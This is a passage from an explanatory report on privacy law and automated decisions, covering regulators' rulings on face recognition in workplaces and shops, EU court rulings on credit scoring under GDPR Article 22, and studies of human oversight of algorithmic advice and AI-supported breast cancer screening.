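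Even when people consent to face recognition, its use must still be proportionate. The Swedish authority found a separate breach that did not depend on whether the pupils consented: the school had collected more data, and more intrusively, than it needed to check attendance.

### Clocking in at Serco

Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres for councils and community trusts, did not ask its staff for consent when it began scanning their faces in 2017 to clock them in and out. Two sites also scanned fingerprints. The ICO's *Enforcement Notice* (2024) covers 38 sites, 2,283 employees and about 7 million scans. The ICO began investigating in 2019 after someone who worked for it happened to see a scanner at one of the centres.

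Serco argued that it needed the scans to fulfil its employment contracts and to pursue its legitimate interests, both of which are grounds for using personal data without consent. The ICO still considered whether staff could refuse, because it had to judge whether Serco was treating them fairly. Under Serco's staff procedures, refusing to enrol could lead to disciplinary action. When one employee complained, the company offered a meeting with the scanner's supplier and said the employee would have to use the system on returning to work. Since 2021 Serco's policy had been to consider an alternative if someone raised concerns, but it did not make this clear to staff. The ICO thought many would not have dared to object even if they had known, given the employer's power over them.

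Serco replied that the scanners made clocking in easier and that staff had not complained in five years, according to the BBC's *Leisure firm told scanning staff faces is illegal*. The notice records one complaint to the company and one to the regulator. Two complaints from more than 2,000 people is still very few, but that is poor evidence of agreement when staff risk a disciplinary hearing for speaking up.

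The ICO gave Serco three months to stop using biometric data for attendance checks at all the sites and to destroy any data it had no legal duty to keep. It sent similar notices to Serco's Jersey company and seven trusts. It imposed no fine but could do so if Serco disobeyed.

### Why a roll-call was good enough

The Dutch fraud case suggested that courts almost never prefer a slower method at the necessity step, but the Swedish and British regulators both did. Capacity partly explains the difference. A clerk who compares files by hand leaves most of a district unchecked, but a teacher can call every name in every lesson, and a card reader can record every shift. Because these slower methods do the whole job, the camera adds only convenience.

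The legal standard was also slightly different. Datainspektionen relied on a recital that allows the use of personal data only if other methods would not achieve the purpose satisfactorily, so a roll-call can be enough even if it works less well than a camera. The ICO similarly asked whether Serco could reasonably achieve the same result by less intrusive means, and named identity cards, fobs and sign-in sheets.

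Whether face recognition is proportionate depends largely on how the deployer describes its aim. Serco said that only biometrics could eliminate "buddy punching", in which one employee clocks in for another. This may well be true, and it would make face scans necessary if the aim were to eliminate the practice completely. The ICO took the aim to be paying people for the hours they worked. Cards achieve this for everyone who uses them honestly, and Serco could discipline the rest. The company admitted that only a minority had cheated, supplied no figures, and could not show that it had considered disciplinary action before scanning everybody.

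The Swedish decision is less thorough on this point. The board argued that checks of the manual register revealed errors and that face recognition was the best of several methods it had tested. Another used radio tags, which many pupils forgot to bring, according to Forrester. Datainspektionen answered only that schools can check attendance in less intrusive ways. It did not ask how many mistakes teachers make or how much harm these do. If wrong entries were causing pupils to lose their student finance, a more accurate register would benefit the pupils as well as the school. But the board would have had to prove this, and even then, Datainspektionen found no law that expressly let schools use biometric data for the register.

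### Bunnings and Kmart

Shops that use face recognition scan everyone who walks in. They cannot sensibly ask for consent, because the people they are looking for would refuse. Australia's Privacy Act normally requires consent for collecting biometric data, but one exception applies if a company has reason to suspect unlawful activity and reasonably believes it needs the data to take appropriate action.

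Between 2018 and 2021 the hardware chain Bunnings compared the faces of people entering its stores with a database of individuals it considered high-risk. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* puts the number of stores at 62. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* mentions thousands of people, which must be far too low for that many stores. In November 2024 Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind decided that the practice was unlawful. Monash University reports that she found customers had not consented and did not know about the scans, because signs were unclear and sometimes missing. She also found that Bunnings had not trained its staff properly and had no clear policy on the data it held. She accepted that the technology could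 reduce violence and theft, but thought that scanning everybody went beyond the minimum that Bunnings reasonably needed.

Her second decision concerned Kmart, a discount chain that wanted to stop people from claiming refunds for goods they had not bought. Kind (2025), in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)*, describes a system that ran in one store from June 2020 and in 28 by the end of 2021. Cameras captured each customer's face at the entrance and again at the returns counter. The software compared the second image with two databases, one of suspected refund fraudsters from all 28 stores and one of everyone who had recently entered that store. If a customer asked for a refund in suspicious circumstances, for instance without a receipt, staff could call up footage of them entering, presumably to see what they had been carrying.

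That second database made Kmart's system more intrusive than a watchlist, because the software had to keep every visitor's face for a time in case they later came to the counter. By contrast, the Metropolitan Police's software immediately deletes the template of any passer-by who doesn't trigger an alert. iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy* reports that Kmart's system may have affected "hundreds of thousands" of people.

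According to the OAIC's *Kmart's use of facial recognition to tackle refund fraud unlawful*, Kind considered the estimated value of the fraud relative to Kmart's total operations and profits, and the system's limited effectiveness. She concluded that Kmart could not reasonably have believed that the benefits outweighed the harm to privacy. Kmart had switched the system off in July 2022, four days after the investigation began. Kind ordered the company not to repeat the practice, to publish an apology and an explanation, and to keep the remaining data for a year before destroying it.

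Comparing the loss with the company's turnover is questionable. The same cameras intrude on customers' privacy equally in a corner shop and in a large chain, yet this comparison would make them easier for the corner shop to justify, even if both lost the same amount per customer. The comparison makes more sense as a test of whether the company needs the cameras. If fraud hardly affects its results, it can afford to tolerate some fraud or pay for slower checks at the counter.

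### The tribunal's review

On 4 February 2026 Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the central finding against Bunnings. According to Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial*, the chain did not need customers' permission to scan their faces, since it could show that its stores had a recurring problem with violence, threats and serious theft. The tribunal regarded face recognition as a suitable and effective response to crime by repeat offenders, according to Bright Law's *Case note*. This is a judgement about whether the tool fits the problem, not a measurement of how many assaults the cameras prevented.

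Although Bunnings won in part, the tribunal upheld the findings that it had failed to notify customers properly and should have carried out a formal, documented risk assessment. The law firm Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* warns other companies that the ruling depends heavily on the facts of the case. The OAIC has since revised its guidance for retailers to reflect the ruling, and still refers to a "high bar".

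The two Australian results are compatible, but they come from different decision-makers. Kind decided the Kmart case a little over five months before the tribunal corrected her reading of the exceptions in the Bunnings case. A tribunal reviewing the Kmart case might also have been more generous to the company, but it would still have had to weigh Kmart's weaker aim, the database of all visitors and the doubts about whether the system worked.

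The tribunal's ruling does not fully protect self-determination. A clear sign at the door lets customers choose to shop elsewhere, a choice they never had if they learn about the cameras years later from a newspaper. If consent is unnecessary, customers have a say only through notice, so it seems wrong to treat missing signs as a minor fault in an otherwise lawful system.

### The Foodstuffs trial

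New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, examined a face recognition system while Foodstuffs North Island was testing it in 25 supermarkets between February and September 2024. Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* reports that the system scanned more than 225.9 million faces, in a country of about five million people. That is roughly 50,000 scans per store per day over six months, so the cameras must have captured many customers several times on each visit.

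Webster said the supermarket trial of facial recognition was effective at reducing harmful behaviour, especially serious violent incidents, and found that it complied with the Privacy Act (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*). The level of intrusion was high because the cameras collected every visitor's face, but the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level (The Lawyer Mag, *Grocery's trial use of facial recognition technology deemed compliant under Privacy Act*).

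According to RNZ (2025), Foodstuffs required two trained members of staff to confirm each match. Staff could not put anyone under 18, or anyone they thought vulnerable, on the watchlist. Foodstuffs also restricted access to the system and did not allow the images to be used as training data. Stores did not share their watchlists, which limits the consequences of a mistake because a person wrongly listed at one supermarket can still buy food at another. Kmart, by contrast, shared its list of suspects among all the stores in its pilot.

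Human review did not catch every error. Staff approached nine people they had mistaken for someone else and asked two of them to leave, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*. A woman whom a Rotorua supermarket had wrongly thrown out took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal and argued that the technology was discriminatory. The number of people whom staff approached because of an alert would be a better denominator for the nine errors than the total of 225.9 million scans, since hardly any of those scans could have led to a confrontation. In *Guest post*, on the website of a civil liberties group, Sagen argues that the inquiry report itself reveals serious problems with accuracy.

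Webster wanted improvements before Foodstuffs used the system permanently or in more stores, according to 1News' *Foodstuffs successfully trials facial recognition* (2025). The privacy consultant Daimhin Warner notes in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the finding is "not a green light" for other retailers either.

### How the safety of staff was weighed

All three retailers said that they were protecting people. Foodstuffs called the safety of its staff and customers the "sole driver" of its trial. Kmart told SBS News, for *Unlawful*, that thefts were increasing and often came with violence or antisocial behaviour towards its staff. Protecting people is a weightier aim than shortening queues or keeping accurate timesheets. The weak position of Serco's staff was a reason against face recognition, but a cashier's weak position is a reason for it, because she cannot choose her customers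 or easily leave a job where people threaten her.

The outcomes depended on how closely each system targeted the danger. Bunnings had evidence of violence in its stores and searched for people it considered high-risk. Foodstuffs targeted serious offending and could point to fewer violent incidents. Kmart used its cameras to check refunds. Violence was relevant there only because some of the suspected fraudsters had threatened people, and catching the others would not make staff safer.

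A retailer that uses safety to justify face recognition should count assaults and threats separately from thefts. Suppose a chain installs the cameras in 20 stores and compares them with 20 similar stores that have none. If thefts fall by a fifth and assaults stay the same, the cameras have reduced the company's losses but have not made staff safer. The chain should also compare the cameras with guards or more evening staff, which protect employees without scanning anyone, although a guard cannot remember hundreds of faces.

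### New Zealand's biometrics code

New Zealand has since turned this kind of reasoning into binding rules. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) has applied to new systems since 3 November 2025 and to older ones since 3 August 2026. It covers companies and public bodies, but not health agencies that handle biometric health information.

Rule 1 of the code closely follows the proportionality test. An organisation needs a lawful purpose connected with its activities. The biometric system must be effective in achieving that purpose, and there must be no alternative that could reasonably achieve it as effectively with less privacy risk. The organisation must also adopt reasonable safeguards and believe, on reasonable grounds, that the processing is proportionate to the likely impact on people.

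For this last step, the code ranks the benefits. A benefit to the public, or a clear benefit to the people whose data the system uses, only has to outweigh the privacy risk, but a private benefit to the organisation has to do so "to a substantial degree". Preventing assaults in a supermarket would probably count as a public benefit, while lower stock losses are mainly a private one. This makes a system like Kmart's harder to justify, but it also gives retailers a reason to describe theft control as safety. HGM Legal's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025 introduced to New Zealand* notes that the official guidance is weighted heavily against commercial justifications.

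The code is more lenient than the GDPR towards pilots. An organisation that cannot yet show that its system is effective and necessary may run a trial for up to six months and extend it once by up to six more. It must tell people about the trial, and the requirements on safeguards and proportionality apply from the first day. A school, for example, could not scan pupils just to find out whether they objected, because it would already need reasonable grounds to believe the intrusion was proportionate.

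### Effects on Māori

The code also requires organisations to consider the cultural effects of biometric processing on Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand. The corresponding principle in the Privacy Act does not require this. According to Sharp Tudhope's *Eye on Privacy Compliance*, the assessment covers tikanga Māori (Māori customs and values) and Māori data sovereignty (the idea that Māori should have authority over data about them). It also covers the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840.

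Self-determination can extend from individuals to a group. The German census judgment gave each person a right to decide about their own data, subject to limits. But suppose a supermarket's software confuses Māori faces more often than others. A Māori shopper can accept the risk of being misidentified for herself, but not for other Māori shoppers, and none of them can lower it by choosing individually. Only a decision they make together, for instance through their iwi (tribe), could settle whether the supermarket should use the software and on what terms.

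Rule 1 requires the supermarket to take the effects on Māori into account. But the supermarket makes the assessment itself and does not have to reach an agreement with any Māori body, so Māori have no formal say in the decision. Tahu Kukutai, a professor of demography at the University of Waikato, criticised the code on similar grounds before it took effect. In Biometric Update's *Māori expert criticizes New Zealand's biometric code*, she says the cultural assessment falls short of Māori expectations and of what the regulator had indicated during public engagement. Biometric Update's *New Zealand biometrics code faces Māori criticism over consent* quotes her on the risks that concern Māori, including racial profiling, misidentification and the misuse of their biometric information.

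The Foodstuffs inquiry did not settle whether face recognition is biased against Māori and Pacific people. A laboratory test, like the one the Metropolitan Police commissioned, could settle this without the supermarkets having to record their customers' ethnicity. If Māori volunteers took part, a Māori body could decide what happens to their images.

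## Credit scoring and the right to a human decision

A poor credit score can hurt a person's chances with every lender that buys it, whereas someone who dislikes the cameras in one supermarket can shop at another. Software estimates how likely someone is to repay, and lenders use the resulting score to choose their customers. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts such decisions if no human takes part in them. Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice, both about credit assessments, settled much of what the article covers and what explanation people can demand. Neither ruling examined whether human involvement helps the applicant. The best evidence on that question comes from experiments.

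### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and either has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, in which software evaluates personal characteristics such as someone's finances, health or reliability. The GDPR's recitals give the examples of the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. An online shop's choice of which advertisement to show would usually affect people too little for Article 22 to apply.

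The article is worded as a "right", but the EU Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent to make automated decisions must at least let the person obtain human intervention (a form of human review), express their point of view and contest the decision. Under the court's case law, a statute that authorises automated decisions must guarantee the same rights. Automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

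In lending, consent is the weakest of these exceptions, because a person who urgently needs money is in much the same position as someone applying for housing benefit. The contract exception is more plausible, but the lender must show that automation is necessary, not just cheaper.

### From score to refusal

The first ruling concerned a woman whom the court calls OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. To calculate a score, SCHUFA assigns a person to a group of people with comparable characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as they did. The lender receives the score and decides whether to grant the loan. According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, a bank employee made the final decision. That made little difference because, as the German court that heard the case found, banks almost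 always refuse a loan if the score is too low.

OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

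The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said that it decided nothing. The bank made the decision and could point to an employee at the end of the process, but it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. An applicant who wanted to know what had counted against her therefore could not get an answer from either.

On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. As Noguera notes, companies had previously assumed that human involvement at the last step kept them outside Article 22.

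The judges did not put a number on "draws strongly". Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another refuses 55 because its officers also consider payslips and savings. The first bank clearly draws strongly on the score and the second probably does not. The agency may have calculated both scores in the same way, yet it needs an exception under Article 22 only for the first. To know whether it needs one, the agency would have to find out how its customers treat low scores in practice. A bank's contractual promise to consider other evidence would not be enough if its officers ignored it.

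Credit scoring can remain lawful under this ruling if an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court thought only section 31 of Germany's data protection act could provide one. That section requires a scientifically recognised statistical method, forbids scores based only on addresses and limits which unpaid debts may count. But it regulates the use of scores rather than their calculation, so the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was sufficient. The EU court left this question to the Wiesbaden court, and added that national law may not fix in advance the result of balancing the two sides' interests.

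### The explanation for a €10 contract

The second case shows how hard it can be to get an explanation, even when little money is involved. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency replied that everything it had not already told her was protected as a trade secret.

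The agency had told her little of use. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit, although the operator had turned her down for bad credit. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, then declared that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had provided nothing new.

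CK went back to court, which appointed an expert. The expert said she needed the data behind each factor, the value she had received for each, the mathematical formula and the ranges within which different data led to the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

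The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied, in a form that lets them understand which of their data it used and how. The judges derived this from the right to contest a decision, which people can hardly use without knowing the reasons for the decision. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The judges suggested that a company could instead say how far different data would have changed the result. For example, it might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months.

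An explanation of this kind helps someone who wants to reapply or correct an entry, but it does not prove that the company is telling the truth. CK had good reason to want proof, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she could demand the profile the operator had actually relied on and an explanation of why it differed from the score she had received.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the judges held that EU law does not allow this. Their solution resembles the confidential inspection that could have saved the Dutch SyRI system, in that an outsider checks the method without publishing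 it. Its weakness is the effort it takes, since more than five years passed between CK's first victory in court and the EU ruling, and few people would pursue a case for that long over a phone contract.

### Why lenders automate

Lenders automate because software is faster, cheaper and more consistent than loan officers. The cost argument is strongest for small loans. If someone borrows €600 at 8% interest and repays it in 12 monthly instalments, the lender earns about €26. A loan officer who costs €40 an hour and spends half an hour on the application uses up €20 of that. A lender that had to review every application would charge more or stop making small loans, which would hurt many of the people the review was meant to protect.

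This is a good argument against reviewing every application, but a weaker one against reviewing refusals on request. If a lender refuses 200 of 1,000 applications and 30 of the refused applicants ask for a review, its officers spend 15 hours on reviews instead of 500.

Consistency matters because two officers may treat the same file differently, and one officer may treat similar people differently. An EU experiment described below found that German and Italian professionals each preferred applicants of their own nationality. A score applies the same rule to everyone, although the rule may be unfair.

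Under the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, a lender that uses automated processing to assess a borrower must provide human intervention if the borrower asks for it, including an explanation and a review of the decision. Unlike Article 22, the directive also covers partly automated decisions, so a lender cannot avoid this duty by having an employee confirm each score. The directive set 20 November 2026 as the date for the new rules to apply. Noguera also expects the SCHUFA reasoning to affect other fields where companies rely heavily on automated assessments, such as insurance, housing and employment.

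### Do reviewers correct the machine?

These rights make human review the main safeguard for loan applicants, so the review itself should pass the suitability step of the proportionality test. Reviewers reduce the harm of an intrusive score only if they find and reverse wrong refusals. If they don't, a court should weigh the score as if nobody had reviewed it, even when the bank cites its reviewers as a defense.

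The best-known criticism is Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which collects 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does; 14 stress the discretion of the person using the algorithm; and seven demand that human involvement be "meaningful". Green then compares what these policies expect of people with research on how people use automated advice.

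Most of the research on human review of automated decisions was discouraging. People often show automation bias, deferring to a system even when other evidence contradicts it. London police officers, for instance, judged face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When people do override a system, they tend to do so in the wrong cases. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. Explanations of a system's advice did not reliably help, and sometimes led people to trust wrong advice more.

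Green argues from these findings that oversight policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. His survey covers other people's studies, many of them from laboratories or American criminal justice, and does not estimate an average effect. He also mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence is therefore a good reason not to assume that review works, but it does not show that review always fails.

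### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the question on people who make such decisions for a living. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. These participants added up numbers for five minutes, to represent work performance. They also received money that tripled in value and chose how much to return, to represent repaying a loan.

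The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" kind used neither. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI adviser, 474 had the fair one and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. Those with the generic AI knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

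The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI they had favoured women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender difference but not the preference based on nationality, and the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much as without AI.

At the same time, they did not follow either AI very closely. Even when it graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always accepting the advice, which supports the lenders' case for automation. But the experiment also reveals a temptation for lenders. The generic model for lending predicted correctly in 91.7% of cases and the fair one in 84.5%, so a bank that cared only about accuracy would have chosen the discriminatory model. (These figures may be too high,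 because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of people.)

The task involved sums and small stakes, so it differed from a decision on a real loan. Still, the participants were professionals who had a warning that many bank employees would not get, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

### Two newer experiments

Recruitment provides a second test. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés with simulated AI models. Participants chose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs, from systems analyst to housekeeper, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Without AI, or with a neutral one, they selected white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI was moderately biased, they followed its bias, whichever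 group it favoured, and they were only slightly more cautious when the bias was severe, as HR Dive reports. They picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, according to a later paper, *BiasLab* (2026).

Wilson's participants followed the AI much more closely than the European professionals did, but neither group filtered out its bias. This suggests that a bank's staff would have to distrust the software in the right cases, and that just telling them to trust it less would not solve the problem.

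When a company that has bought an unpaid debt sues the borrower and the borrower does not respond, the court can order payment by "default judgment" after checking the company's papers. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) examined 188 such cases in which the court had ordered payment. It found that the court should not have ordered payment in 4% of them and should have ordered a smaller amount in another 10%.

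The researchers then built an assistant that checks seven requirements, such as whether the company can prove that it owns the debt. For each, it gives a recommendation and highlights the relevant passages in the original documents. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were on average 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement than those who did not. The gains were largest where the students had to search through many pages.

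This success does not carry over directly to credit scores, because a loan officer cannot look up whether an applicant will repay next year the way a law student can open a file and see whether a contract is there. Review is therefore more promising for the facts behind a score than for the prediction. An officer can discover that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name, or that the applicant paid it long ago.

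### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a person can reduce a system's risks only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions translate into fairly practical requirements for a bank.

An officer has authority if she can approve a loan against the score without being penalized for it. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. An officer whose bonus falls with every default has a reason to confirm every refusal, even if the manual allows her to overrule it.

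She also needs time. The Los Angeles files averaged about 55 pages, and the court's attorneys had about four minutes for each, so they would have had to read nearly 14 pages a minute. The research assistants who checked the same cases for Worledge and colleagues took 14 minutes per case.

Competence includes knowing what a score cannot show and when to override it, and the professionals in the European experiment asked for more guidance on this. Training reduces automation bias but, as Green points out, does not eliminate it. Telling reviewers how the system fails may be more effective. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), non-experts decided simulated parole cases alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an indication of whether its bias was low or high. The information about bias made their decisions fairer.

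For credit, independent information is probably the most important condition. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it has to improve on a model that the bank bought because it predicts better than people do. If the applicant can supply information the model lacks, the reviewer has an advantage. Kandikatla and Radeljić give the examples of a recent change of job and temporary financial hardship. The right to be heard can therefore make decisions more accurate as well as procedurally fairer. Reviewers may also do better if they record a preliminary judgement before they see the score, which has improved results in some experiments.

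### Matching the review to the risk

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has turned similar conditions into practical advice. *TechDispatch on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a paper it published in 2025, analysed common misconceptions and proposed improvements. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, builds on that paper. The checklist is designed to help EU institutions assess themselves and does not test legal compliance, but a bank could use most of it.

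Its starting point is that oversight should be proportionate to the risk. A low-risk system may need only light checks, whereas a high-risk one needs formal and fail-safe procedures. Any system that may affect individuals needs measures such as training on automation bias, a record of the reasons for each decision, and an accessible way to appeal. When a decision has legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, at least two people should check the case independently and follow a set procedure to resolve any disagreement.

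The EDPS recommends that staff who supervise a system and can intervene have a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during the review. They should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisals if they suspect a general fault. Auditors should examine a sample of the decisions, for example 10%, that includes both favourable and unfavourable ones.

A bank that applied proportionality to lending might have one officer review a refused overdraft of €200 and two officers review a refused mortgage. But the sum is only a rough guide to the risk. A small loan to repair a car someone needs for work may matter more to them than a larger loan for a holiday.

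A bank can't easily tell from the number of overrides whether its reviewers are doing their job. Data protection authorities have warned that if people almost always agree with the system, its decisions may count as solely automated. But the EDPS says a system that needs frequent intervention is badly designed and should not go into use. Both can be right, so the bank needs a better measure. The checklist suggests planting anomalies to see whether staff notice them.

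Suppose a bank gives two reviewers the same 100 test refusals, 20 of which contain a planted mistake. The first reverses 15 of the faulty refusals and 4 of the sound ones. The second reverses 19 refusals at random, which would correct only about 4 of the faulty ones. Both have an override rate of 19%, so without such a test, the bank cannot tell from that rate how well a reviewer protects applicants from mistakes.

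Green would require this kind of evidence before a system goes into use. Under his proposal, a public agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to approve the plan. A private bank has no electorate, but its regulator could demand the same evidence.

### Dignity and accountability

Human review may also have value that error rates do not measure. Green himself sets out the argument that decisions requiring ethical judgement and attention to context should respond to the individual, which only a human can do. People also tend to find it dehumanising when an algorithm evaluates them. SCHUFA, for example, scores credit applicants by what comparable people did. Someone who was careless with money at 20 and has since changed may want to explain this to a person who can take it into account,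 even if the answer is still no.

The applicant's dignity is a serious reason for human review, and accuracy experiments cannot refute it. But review respects that dignity only if the reviewer has the time and authority to reconsider the decision. An officer who listens politely but cannot change the result shows the applicant little respect. A sympathetic hearing also does not make up for being wrongly refused a loan because of a bad score.

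Accountability is a second reason. Sterz and colleagues focus on reducing risk but mention accountability and human autonomy as other possible aims of oversight. An applicant can argue with a named officer who has to give reasons. But that officer may also be blamed for decisions other people made. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers who had used the system, although others had chosen to buy and deploy it. A bank should therefore hold responsible both the officer who signs the letter and the managers who select the score and set the cut-off.

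If the purpose is self-determination, applicants should also be free to decline a human decision. An Italian living in Germany might reasonably prefer a score that ignores nationality to a loan officer who favours Germans. A right to review on request respects that choice better than compulsory review does. But many people never use such rights. In Los Angeles, for example, only 6% of people sued over debts respond. A lender that wants to find its mistakes therefore also has to check a random sample of refusals, whether or not the applicants contested them.

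## AI in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening starts with human review, whereas a bank that lets people appeal adds it after software has made a decision. In Europe, two radiologists usually read every image, and clinics that are short of radiologists want to know how much of this work they can safely cut. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested using an AI risk score to set the number of radiologists who read each mammogram. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the software never cleared a woman by itself.

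### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend two readers for each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) because one reader alone misses more cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that the second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, screening 100,000 women takes 100,000 extra readings to find 44 more cancers, and nearly all of those readings are of healthy breasts. If an image is hard to judge, two radiologists discuss it at a consensus meeting and either clear the woman or recall her for further tests.

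In the trial, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. If the program failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the image without the software's marks on suspicious spots, then looked again with the marks visible. They were instructed to recall women in the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but the decision remained theirs. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

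Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 92% had a single reader. About 7% had a score of 10. The radiologists found cancer in one in 14 of these women, who accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found. Among women with scores of 1 to 7, the radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,000. The usual practice gives both groups the same amount of human review, although their risk differs more than 300-fold.

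The weakness of this design is that a cancer the software underrates gets less scrutiny, from a reader who has just seen a reassuring score. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores on purpose, expecting them to recall fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers among women with high scores. This relies on the same human tendency that makes loan officers poor reviewers. They also warn that radiologists may come to rely on the software too much once it has a good reputation.

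### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women, after their X-rays, to have the images read with AI support or by two readers without AI. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women did not. The researchers could have stopped the trial after about 80,000 women if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000. The rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group.

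*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the results for all the women. AI support reduced the number of readings by 44.2% and raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. The rate of false positives, in which a recalled woman turns out not to have cancer, hardly changed.

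The main question, whether AI affects the rate of interval cancers, took two more years to answer. Interval cancers are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, and they tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

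Scaled up to a programme of 100,000 women, the trial's results look like this:

| Per 100,000 women | Two readers | AI-supported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 207,500 | 115,500 | −92,000 |
| Women recalled | 1,942 | 2,093 | +151 |
| False positives | 1,447 | 1,455 | +8 |
| Cancers found at screening | 496 | 637 | +141 |
| In situ cancers among these | 85 | 128 | +43 |
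| Interval cancers | 176 | 155 | −21 |

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 mammograms an hour. At that rate, the programme would save 1,840 hours, nearly a year of one radiologist's full-time work. The trial did not time the readings, and a radiologist who knows that nobody will check her reading may read more slowly.

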